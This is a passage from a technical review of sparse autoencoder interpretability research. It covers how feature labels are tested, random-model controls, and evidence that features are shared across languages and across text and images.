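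- 2 if it was loosely related to the activating text, or related to something nearby,
- 3 if it clearly identified the activating text.

Text that strongly activated a feature matched its label very well. The weaker the activation, the less well the text matched. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on text about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The transit feature was strongly active on text about trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly active on assembly instructions for putting parts through particular holes.

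The drift has several possible explanations. Activation strength may indicate how confident the model is that the concept is present, or how central an example is. The dictionary may have separated the features badly, interference may be adding faint false readings, or the label may be slightly wrong. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. Templeton and colleagues were not very worried, because strong activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. They had also seen that setting weak activations to zero could improve specificity without increasing reconstruction error much.

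The researchers chose these four features because the labels were straightforward, so the results are weak evidence about the millions of others. A comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons gives better evidence. Claude 3 Opus labelled both groups and predicted their activations on held-out text. On average the features scored significantly higher, and also did better on the 0-to-3 scale than neurons from the layer just below.

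Most of the features also did not closely match any single neuron. The team took a random subset of the features in the smallest dictionary and correlated each with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. In 2024 this was good evidence that dictionary learning had found something that reading neurons would have missed, although researchers are again disputing how readable neurons are.

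### What activating examples cannot show

Top examples make a label look more accurate than it is because they are an extreme sample. The one-layer model's Arabic script feature looks nearly perfect if judged only by its top examples, but most of the text that barely activated it was in other scripts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) checks for this by scoring labels again on randomly selected fragments of text, and concludes that its features' high scores were not an artefact of using top examples.

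Random fragments help researchers check specificity at low activations. Sensitivity is harder to check, and Templeton and colleagues did not manage to measure it rigorously at scale. They would have needed an unbiased sample of text about each concept, and text written by a language model on request is not an unbiased sample. Many features may also represent something narrower than their labels, so when a feature is inactive on text that fits its label, it is unclear whether the feature or the label is wrong. The problem gets worse as concepts become more abstract.

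In July 2024, Anthropic tested features on existing text instead of newly written examples. For each of the four concepts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets and rated the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. A feature counted as detecting the concept if it was active anywhere in a relevant snippet. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare in this text to test. For the other three concepts, the team concluded that the published labels described the features imperfectly, and found some evidence that broad topics are spread across several features.

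Researchers can also avoid ambiguity about a feature's label by testing the feature without one. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's research series, describes a test that uses a feature's top examples to predict which other examples will activate it. One difficulty is that dictionaries contain clusters of features that seem to represent much the same concept but are active in different contexts.

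Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, also worked without labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked for 10 new ones like them. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it. Most features in a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had high sensitivity. But a feature can be unreliable even when its examples are easy to name. Of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

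The failures seem to reflect problems with the features rather than poor imitations in the new passages. Human raters compared some of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with real activating examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the feature's other examples, compared with 83% of the real ones.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. These averages are probably too high, because the method excludes features that are rare or that need a long context. In the million-feature dictionaries, it excluded 79% of features. It also measures sensitivity only to text like the examples, which can be much narrower than the concept. A feature for harmful requests could score 1.0 while missing every kind of harmful request that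 was not among its 15 example passages.

Tian and colleagues also found that the new passages were less likely to activate the feature when the instructions included an automated label. They attributed this to the labels being too general.

Researchers can also test a label by looking for counterexamples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) starts with a quick test of features that seem to represent reasoning, inserting the tokens that activate them most into other text. If adding "therefore" to a recipe activates a supposed reasoning feature, the feature probably represents the word. For the remaining features, a language model studies their activations on reasoning text and tries to construct two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activates the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning text that don't activate it. The model then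 revises the description to fit. One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a feature is active on all and only reasoning, but it doesn't show how often the label fails on ordinary text, which a measure of sensitivity does.

### Describing a feature from its weights

Examples record when a feature is active, and leave open what the model does with it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read part of the answer from the weights, without any text or labelling model. Let w be a feature's encoder list and d its decoder direction. For each token t in the vocabulary, the model has a list e_t with which it represents the token as input, and a list u_t with which it scores the token as a possible output. Then

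- w · e_t estimates how strongly token t switches the feature on,
- u_t · d estimates how much the feature raises the score of t as the next token (after the model's usual rescaling of d).

Liu and Deng called a feature semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation of them, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. On the output side, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2's 2B and 9B models met these criteria, averaged over layers. Liu and Deng chose the cutoffs using the median of one layer two-thirds of the way up, so these figures are better for comparing layers than for counting meaningful features.

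The share was highest in the first and last layers of Gemma 2 and lower in between. Descriptions in terms of single tokens therefore work least well in its middle layers, and Templeton and colleagues expected the most abstract features to be in the middle of a model. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share on the output side rose from almost zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last, while the input side showed roughly the reverse.

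Unlike automated labelling, the method can't produce a fluent but empty description. However, it can only describe what shows up in individual tokens. One feature that passed has top tokens meaning "your" in English, Korean, Thai and other languages. Another has "ex", "Ex", "EX" and "exh", which are spelled similarly but don't share a meaning. A feature that fails may still do something useful, such as changing which earlier tokens the next layer's attention fetches information from. Liu and Deng measure that separately.

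### Random models and random features

If automated scores measure what a model has learned, they should drop sharply for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder.

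The main score came from a task called fuzzing. The judge reads a label and passages with certain tokens marked, then identifies the passages where the marked tokens activate the feature. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random list every time it appeared.

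That control helps to explain the result. In a random model, every occurrence of "bridge" still starts from the same list of numbers, and the random layers do not erase it. Text is also sparse, since most words are absent at any given point. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by a table of random weights W gives

W(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …) = α₁(Wφ₁) + α₂(Wφ₂) + …

which is a sum of new directions with the same sparse strengths. An autoencoder can find these directions, and a labelling model can correctly describe one as "the word 'bridge'". The label is accurate, but the structure came from the text and not from training.

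The two kinds of model differed in ways the scores did not reflect. Features from random models tended to be active on one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while features in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still find meaningful features in trained models, but that a high average label score is not enough to show that they do.

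Bricken and colleagues had also found that automated scores separated their trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap between the two in their smallest models than in their largest. They also cite work on chess in which autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Chess concepts such as a fork are not single tokens, so autoencoders cannot easily recover them from a random model.

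A second kind of control keeps the trained model and randomises part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed either the encoder lists or the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, the decoder directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders came close to ordinary ones on several standard measures:

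| Measure | Restricted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Automated label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This weakens the case for citing such scores as proof that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. However, the version with movable directions is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the starting one. That is far more than the 0.02 or so that is typical for two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, so the movable directions can still learn a lot. Even when the directions are completely fixed, the encoder can learn when to switch each feature on, which is all that a label score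 measures.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to count how many an autoencoder recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, a TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of them and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so the usual measure of reconstruction did not show this difference.

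Neither control has been run on Claude 3 Sonnet, whose features scored higher than its neurons on the same kind of automated measure. A feature cannot pass the more demanding tests just by recognising a token. There is no reason to expect a random model to represent "bridge" and its Chinese translation in similar ways, so a feature that is active on both is much better evidence of learning than a high label score.

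## Evidence across human languages

Templeton and colleagues tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in parentheses. In every example they showed, this feature had a higher average activation than any other in the dictionary. Shared spelling can hardly explain this, because the Chinese and Vietnamese names translate the meaning of "Golden Gate Bridge", the Greek name spells out its sound, and all of these languages except Vietnamese use a non-Latin script.

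The test was only a basic check of sensitivity, covering one feature the team already knew well and one very famous landmark. The sentences also mention other things near the bridge, such as San Francisco and the strait. Templeton and colleagues write that many of their features are multilingual, but they give no count.

### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied multilingual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had the model complete a sentence giving the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, and used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace which features led to the answer. The paths were much the same in all three languages. Features for smallness and for opposites together led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language of the prompt and determined the language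 of the answer.

The team classed 27 features in these graphs as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after the team removed the less important features, so a feature can be active in every language but matter more in some than in others.

They then edited each part of the computation separately. When they suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat, also from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the early features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

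These swaps are better evidence than the shared activity, because features from an English prompt had the expected effect in Chinese. There would be no reason to expect this if the model had a separate mechanism for opposites in each language. However, the synonym swap only took effect at about four times the features' normal activation, and the team used six times. The threshold for an effect was similar in all three languages, which fits a shared mechanism.

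The graphs also leave out an important step, because the method does not trace changes in which earlier tokens the model fetches information from. The features for opposites seem to lead to those for largeness partly through such changes. Lindsey and colleagues say they get satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published examples are among the successes.

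The split between meaning and language also appears without a transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with single neurons in place of learned features. It reports hundreds of neurons that strongly encode language, with a large peak in the final layers. Neurons for the meaning of the word in the question are much rarer and lie in the early and middle layers.

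### How much two languages share

One question about one adjective says little about the rest of the model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore collected paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each layer and each pair of languages, they calculated

overlap = features active in both texts / features active in either text

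Suppose 40 features are active on an English paragraph, 30 on its Chinese translation, and 20 on both. Then 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 features are active on at least one, and the overlap is 20/50 = 0.4. This measure is strict, because the overlap is only 0.4 even though two-thirds of the features active on the Chinese text are also active on the English text. If all of them were, the overlap would still be only 30/40 = 0.75.

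Even unrelated texts score above 0, because almost any two paragraphs share features, such as those for commas or numbers. If two unrelated paragraphs with 40 and 30 active features shared 6 of them, their overlap would be 6/64, or about 0.09. Lindsey and colleagues measured this baseline for each pair of languages. They plot the scores as curves without printing their values, so the study supports comparisons between layers and models rather than a particular figure.

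The overlap between translations was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the difference between the models was especially large for English-Chinese and French-Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features in Haiku is more than twice that in the smaller model.

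Two models are weak evidence for a trend. Each also needed its own transcoder, so part of the difference between them could come from the transcoders. The overlap measure counts every active feature equally, whether it represents the subject of the paragraph or the presence of a list. It shows that translations activate many of the same features, but not how many of those features represent concepts as specific as a bridge.

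### Whether sharing depends on English

Commercial models learn mostly from English text, so the features they share across languages might be English features that the models reuse for other languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the training text, and one further model was trained without any English.

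Their score for how multilingual a feature is uses the number of text sequences on which it is active. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of those sequences in each of the five languages, the score is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₅ ln p₅) / ln 5

A feature active only on German scores 0. One active equally often on German and French scores ln 2 / ln 5, or about 0.43, and one active equally often on all five languages scores 1.

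In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English had the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6, so the middle layers can be shared across languages without English. Four-layer models had similar scores in every layer. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern appears only above some minimum model size. But the four-layer models were also trained on simple children's stories instead of ordinary web text, so the difference may not be due to size alone.

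Unlike overlap between translations, the score does not depend on what the text means, so a feature for full stops can score 1 as easily as a feature for bridges. Harrasse and colleagues partly make up for this weakness by tracing individual sentences, such as a list of the seasons. In these sentences, clusters of features in the middle layers again contributed to the answer in several languages.

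### Grammatical concepts

Grammar is a harder test than adjectives because languages express the same category in very different ways, and some lack it. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features for number, gender, tense and other categories in 23 languages.

They started with sentences in which every word has grammatical labels. For each grammatical category in each language, they trained a linear classifier to detect it from the activations halfway through the model. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each of its features influenced each classifier. They could then compare the 32 most influential features for a category in one language with the 32 for the same category in another.

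The overlap was as high as 50%, or about 21 features in common between two lists of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages that have grammatical gender, which is surprising because gender often has little to do with meaning. The word for "moon" is feminine in French and masculine in German, so a feature for feminine gender that worked in both languages would have to be active on the French word and inactive on the German one.

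Brinkmann and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, with Aya 23 8B, which its developers built for exactly these 23 languages. The overlap was about the same in both models, with a few exceptions. Like the results of Harrasse and colleagues, this suggests that the mixture of languages in the training text affects sharing less than one might expect.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested how much the classifiers depended on multilingual features by removing those features from Llama 3's activations. Removing all of them lowered average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter lowered it to 64%, so a small group of features accounted for most of the drop. However, a feature counted as "multilingual" if it was among the top 32 in at least two languages, which is a loose criterion when there are 23 languages.

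The features were fairly specific to one category. On average, two grammatical values, such as past tense and plural number, shared 13.9% of their multilingual features. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6%, probably because words such as the French "il" express both.

To check whether the model itself uses these features, Brinkmann and colleagues clamped individual features while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and usually left other grammatical categories unchanged. But clamping one feature was not enough to change some categories, and some features with a large influence on a classifier had little effect on what the model wrote.

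Other researchers have compared circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task. In a case study of English and Chinese, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that models use the same circuit for grammatical processes that the two languages share. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B used similar components in different languages, but the signals passing through them clustered by language. The signals differed more between languages with more distant grammar or ancestry, although this correlation rests on only six pairs of languages.

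### Features for a single language

A model needs some features that differ between languages in order to write in the right one. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched for such features in Llama 3.2 1B. They applied sparse autoencoders with about 2 million features in total to the MLP output of all 16 layers, using text in 15 languages.

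The SAE-LAPE method first measures the share of tokens in each language on which a feature is active. It keeps only features that, in at least one language, are active on more than 10% of tokens and at least once in 98% or more of the text examples. It then assigns each remaining feature to every language in which its share is at least half of its highest share. A feature assigned to only one language is language-specific. For example, a feature active on 40% of German tokens and 15% of English ones would count as German, because 15 is less than half of 40. If it were active on 25% of English tokens, it would count as shared.

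The method found 540 language-specific features and 503 shared ones, together about 0.05% of the 2 million. It counts only features that are active in almost any text in at least one language, which excludes features for particular topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The roughly even split therefore does not mean that half of the model's features belong to one language.

Most language-specific features, and most features shared by two to eight languages, were in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Related languages had more features in common. English shared the most features with German, and Russian and Bulgarian also shared many.

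Automated labels suggest a progression from word endings and function words in the early layers to phrases and then to style in the late ones. In the last layer, one English feature was labeled as conversation and storytelling, and another as formal or factual writing. One Thai feature was labeled as the word "Thailand", but the selection rule required it to be active in at least 98% of the Thai examples, so the label can describe only its strongest activations. A Japanese feature was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words, which is possible because selection depended on how often a feature was active, not how strongly.

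Experiments give stronger evidence than the labels do that these features are linked to particular languages. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features for one language, the model became worse at predicting text in that language, while its predictions in other languages changed relatively little. They also used the features to identify the language of a text. They counted how many features for each language were active on each token and chose the language with the highest total. On Llama, this method was slightly less accurate than fastText, a widely used language identification program, but much more accurate than the same method with neurons. On Gemma 2, features and neurons were roughly comparable to fastText overall but weaker on certain languages. Counting favours languages with more features, especially when a text mixes languages.

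Suppressing the features shared by all 15 languages, by contrast, made prediction worse in every language. At the strongest suppression setting, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 10% for English and French, 25% for Chinese and 26% for Turkish.

### When the model settles on a language

The layers where features are found do not show when those features take effect. Qian and Scherrer ran an experiment that separates a model's choice of language from its choice of content. They picked sentences that a model translates well for one language pair, such as Hindi to English, and badly for another, such as Kashmiri to English. They copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time, and looked at how the output changed.

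A copied activation could help by supplying the sentence's content or only a language. To tell which, Qian and Scherrer also copied activations from successful translations of other sentences. If those work just as well, the effect can't depend on the sentence's content.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying activations from one prompt to another had almost no effect before layer 15. At layer 16, activations from prompts for translation into English switched the output to English. The output's similarity to the correct English translation rose by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale, whether the activation came from the same sentence or a different one. Activations from the same sentence began to do better only at layer 17. For most other target languages, the switch came at layers 22 to 24 and worked less often. Copying switched 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, but only 12% from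 Norwegian to Swedish.

Two other models had the same order. The table gives the layer at which each kind of information began to take effect.

| Model | Layers in the model | English | Content | Closely related target languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama the stages were less distinct, because the switch to English built up over several layers and the right content already helped slightly at layer 13.

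Content also began to take effect at layer 17 when Gemma answered multiple-choice questions about a passage. Copying an activation from a language in which the model answered correctly into one in which it failed gave an accuracy of 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing when the activation came from a different question. These results may mean that later layers can use an understanding reached in another language, but each answer was a single letter from A to D, so the copied activation may have contained little more than the choice of letter.

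Copying whole activations, or adding the average difference between successful and failing prompts, switched 76% to 97% of outputs to English. Editing the three to seven most relevant sparse autoencoder features per layer left the figure at its usual 0% to 5%, and editing up to 100 features did no better. Averaging easily finds the direction that causes the switch, but the autoencoder's dictionary has no small set of features for it.

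For closely related languages, by contrast, fifty features captured 91% to 95% of the direction that separates Norwegian from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian, but editing such features did not change the language. That failure is less informative because even copying the entire activation changed the language in only 6% to 7% of cases.

All of these interventions changed only the last token of the prompt, so the layer numbers indicate when information at that position can change the output. If a language choice seems to arrive at layer 24, for example, the model may have computed it earlier at another token.

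### How shared and language-specific features fit together

These results are compatible if an activation in the middle layers contains the meaning and the language as separate terms of the same sum. For the French prompt about opposites, it might look like

h ≈ α₁φ(small) + α₂φ(opposite) + α₃φ(French) + …

Replacing the last direction, which represents the language, with one for Chinese leaves the other terms unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues observed this when they changed the language but kept the question the same. Because the activation still includes a direction for the language, a multilingual feature does not make the whole activation language-neutral.

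The early layers have to assemble the several tokens of a word like the French "contraire" ("opposite") before the multilingual features can become active. In the last layers, the model has to choose a token, and most words belong to particular languages. Harrasse and colleagues found a small number of features in these layers that were active on between 50% and 100% of the tokens in their language. Exchanging one language's features for another's made words in the new language much more likely, though the model usually needed further adjustments to predict exactly the right word.

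Both Harrasse and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues describe the early layers as largely language-specific, while Andrylie and colleagues found few language-specific features there. The selection rule probably explains this apparent disagreement, because many early features represent single words or word fragments, and hardly any word makes up 10% of a language's tokens.

English still has a special position. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for largeness connect more strongly and directly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which rely more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses multilingual features but has English as its default output. In the layer map, English takes effect 8 to 11 layers before the choice between closely related languages, which supports this conclusion.

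The training text seems to cause at least part of this. As Harrasse and colleagues raised the share of English in the training text, the overlap between English-specific features and those specific to other languages rose from 77% to 84%. The dominant language also had fewer features that were active on most of its tokens, as one would expect if the model produces that language by default. English may therefore be the default in these models without being the language in which they represent everything.

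### Languages with little training text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from widely written languages. Lindsey and colleagues measured overlap across three, and Brinkmann and colleagues chose the 23 for which Aya had training text. The dictionaries are also biased toward widely written languages. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs mainly on English, and those that Andrylie and colleagues used for Llama were trained mostly on English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. A search could therefore find no feature for a concept in a rarer language even if the model represents it.

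Harrasse and colleagues offer some evidence about why models do worse in other languages despite their shared features. In their most unequal mixture, Arabic made up only 2.5% of the training text, and the model still learned to predict it reasonably well. When they trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, most of the change was in the late layers, where features for the new language became stronger. This suggests that the shared middle layers were already useful and that the model had more trouble turning meanings into words in the new language.

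Tokenization was another obstacle. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though it had been trained on equal amounts of text from all five languages. The model used layers up to the third to reassemble these words, leaving fewer layers to process their meaning. These were small models, though, and Arabic has far more text available than most languages do.

The experiments by Qian and Scherrer include languages that are much less common in training data. Gemma's translations into Kashmiri were very poor, with an average quality of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fastText classified 92% of its translations from English into Kashmiri as Hindi. Some of these may be errors, because language detection is unreliable for short texts in related languages. But the model's choice of Kashmiri was also unusually easy to override. Activations from other prompts switched the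 output to another language at layer 17, several layers earlier than for most non-English targets, whether or not the activations came from the same sentence.

Qian and Scherrer suggest that failures in such languages may come partly from how and when the model selects a language, and not only from missing knowledge. A model could then have a feature for a concept and still fail to express it in Kashmiri. None of these studies measured how many features a Kashmiri text and its translation share, so it is unknown whether the model has the same features available in Kashmiri.

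## Evidence across text and images

A sentence and its translation are both text, but a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge usually has no words in it. A feature that is active on both the photograph and the bridge's name must therefore be responding to something other than vocabulary or grammar.

Two kinds of model take in both pictures and text, and a result for one may not hold for the other. A vision-language model, such as the open model LLaVA, is a language model with an image encoder attached. The encoder turns patches of a picture into lists of numbers, a small network converts these into the format of the language model's tokens, and the language model's layers then process picture and text together. An embedding model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, has one encoder for pictures and another for captions. Each encoder produces a single list of numbers, called an embedding, and training pulls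 the embedding of a picture towards that of its own caption. CLIP can only measure how well a picture and a caption match, so it cannot write text.

### Neurons in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021), the forerunner of this work, studied single neurons. It described a neuron in CLIP that responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Other neurons each responded to a particular famous person, whether shown in a photograph or sketch or named in text.

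These neurons were all in CLIP's image encoder, so the written words they responded to were pictures of writing. They are therefore evidence that a model can connect a thing with its written name, but not that a picture and a text token activate the same unit. CLIP also sometimes gave writing too much weight. When the researchers stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

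### Images in Claude 3 Sonnet

The features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries could be tested on images as well as text, because the model accepts both. Templeton and colleagues had trained the dictionaries only on activations from text. Even so, all four features whose labels they had checked for specificity, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, were also active on relevant images.

The researchers also started from a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and listed the features active on it. To filter out features that respond to many pictures regardless of content, they discarded every feature also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The strongest remaining features were the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, two that are active on descriptions of San Francisco and on its phone numbers, and one for landmarks and nature trails.

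That is striking for a dictionary with 34 million slots, but the bridge feature ranked first only after the filtering, and a portrait is an easy control. Filtering with a portrait removes what photographs generally have in common. A photograph of another red suspension bridge would have tested whether the feature distinguishes this bridge from similar ones.

More surprisingly, the feature for backdoors in computer code was active on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders and jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside, and on advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. The advertisements may have contained telltale words, but the jewellery probably didn't. The label "backdoors in code" is evidently too narrow, since the feature seems to cover concealed access or surveillance in general. Similarly, a feature for unsafe code was active on pictures of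 people getting past security measures.

The main weakness is that the team picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, with the help of a tool that searched for the images that activated a given feature most strongly. Such a search leaves out relevant images that don't activate the feature, so the study gives no estimate of how many features respond to images, or of how often the backdoor feature is inactive on a picture of a hidden camera.

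### Faces drawn in text

A language model can also receive pictures as text. ASCII art arranges punctuation marks into a drawing, and vector-graphics code lists the shapes in a picture with their positions and sizes. Anthropic's *Visual Features Across Modalities* (October 2025) reported features in Claude models that activate on the eyes of a face in either format, and on written descriptions of eyes. Other features did the same for mouths and ears.

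An eye in vector-graphics code may be just a circle with a position and a radius. The eye feature was active on such a circle when it was part of something the model represented as a face, but not on the same code elsewhere in a drawing, which is a good control. Clamping features also changed the drawing in some cases, for example by turning an ASCII frown into a smile.

A line of code for a circle need not share any words with a sentence about eyes, so shared vocabulary is an unlikely explanation. However, the model reads these drawings as ordinary text tokens, so the result extends the findings from one written form to another, as the multilingual results did, and is little evidence about photographs. It is also based on selected examples.

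### Dictionaries trained on both images and text

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, which combines a language model of 7 billion parameters with CLIP's image encoder. They trained an autoencoder of about 32,000 features at each of five layers, using a mix of 1.5 billion image and text tokens from captioned pictures.

Human raters then examined a random sample of features and neurons. For each one, they separately described the pictures and the text that activated it, then judged whether the descriptions matched. The share with matching descriptions rose from layer to layer for both neurons and features. The features were only slightly easier to interpret than the neurons, so the dictionary was not essential for finding shared concepts in this model.

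A second experiment tested whether the model uses the same directions for pictures and words. Rajaram and colleagues took pairs of classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and subtracted the average activation for one class from the average for the other. Adding the resulting vector to the image tokens changed what the model described. For example, when they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic scene. They then made two kinds of vector from the class names rather than pictures, one from the weights the model uses to score output tokens and one from its activations while reading the names. Neither worked any better than a random vector.

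Rajaram and colleagues' explanation is that text-like features appear on image tokens mainly in the later layers, after the model has copied what it needs from those tokens to the text. In support, they found that setting all the image tokens to zero at any single layer after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of the descriptions. Coherence is a weak measure here, because a fluent description can be of the wrong thing. But steering also had less effect in later layers, which is consistent with their explanation. If they are right, many of the shared features their raters found late in the model contribute little to what it writes about a picture.

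In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found more features shared between text and images in an older model, LLaVA 1.5. They trained an autoencoder on a middle layer while the model captioned ImageNet pictures. For each class, they asked the model a question such as "What is a clock?" without a picture, then showed it a picture of a clock and asked for a description. Many of the top 1% of active features were the same in both cases for nearly every class they examined.

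In the picture condition, Olson and colleagues took the features from the model's written reply, not from the image tokens. A definition of a clock and a description of a clock are both texts about clocks, so they could share features even if the model represented the picture quite differently. Olson and colleagues call the result qualitative and preliminary. A useful baseline would be the feature overlap between the definition of a clock and the description of a shark.

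### How often the two meanings match

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) give the most informative counts in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They trained autoencoders on image patches and text tokens together, at four layers of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One language model described the patches that activated each feature, and another summarised the pictures and the text separately and judged whether the summaries were consistent.

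In an ordinary TopK autoencoder, 66% to 77% of the features with a usable description had one for both images and text, but only 29% to 33% of those had consistent meanings across the two. Liao and colleagues show one feature that is active on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire". Activity on both images and text is therefore a poor test of whether a feature represents the same concept in both.

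The structured autoencoder also changes the training to try to improve the match. Ordinary autoencoders treat each image patch separately, so a feature for a park bench may also be active on the grass around it. The structured autoencoder first groups patches into regions, based on how close they are and how strongly the model attends from one to the other. It then penalizes features that are active in several regions and regions that use many features. Both penalties apply only to images.

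With these penalties, 32% to 37% of the features active on both kinds of input had consistent meanings, a modest improvement at every layer. But many more features responded to images alone. The table shows the share of all describable features that have one consistent meaning across images and text, calculated by multiplying the two published rates.

| Layer | Ordinary: active on both | Ordinary: consistent meaning | Structured: active on both | Structured: consistent meaning |
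|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 23% | 72% | 24% |
| 10 | 77% | 25% | 48% | 18% |
| 15 | 68% | 22% | 40% | 14% |
| 20 | 66% | 20% | 55% | 18% |

By this count, the structured autoencoder has a smaller share of consistent features than the ordinary one at three of the four layers. It makes the remaining shared features cleaner but not more common.

All of these figures depend on the automated descriptions. For a feature about Big Ben, the text summary was "Big Ben" and the picture summary was a tall, ornate clock tower with a pointed spire. A judge could easily miss such a match, which would make the rate of consistent meanings too low. But Liao and colleagues counted any consistency score above zero as a match, which could make the rate too high. When they had a single model summarise the pictures directly, this produced a usable description for only 66% of features at layer 5, compared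 with 99% for the two-step method.

Sharing also does not rise with depth in the ordinary autoencoder, whereas it does in the human ratings for LLaVA-NeXT. The models, raters and dictionary sizes all differ, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

### The modality split in embedding models

The separation between image and text features is often sharper in embedding models. Autoencoders trained on CLIP's image and caption embeddings tend to learn many features that are active only on images or only on captions, even though CLIP is designed to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. Researchers call this the modality split, where a modality is a kind of input such as images or text.

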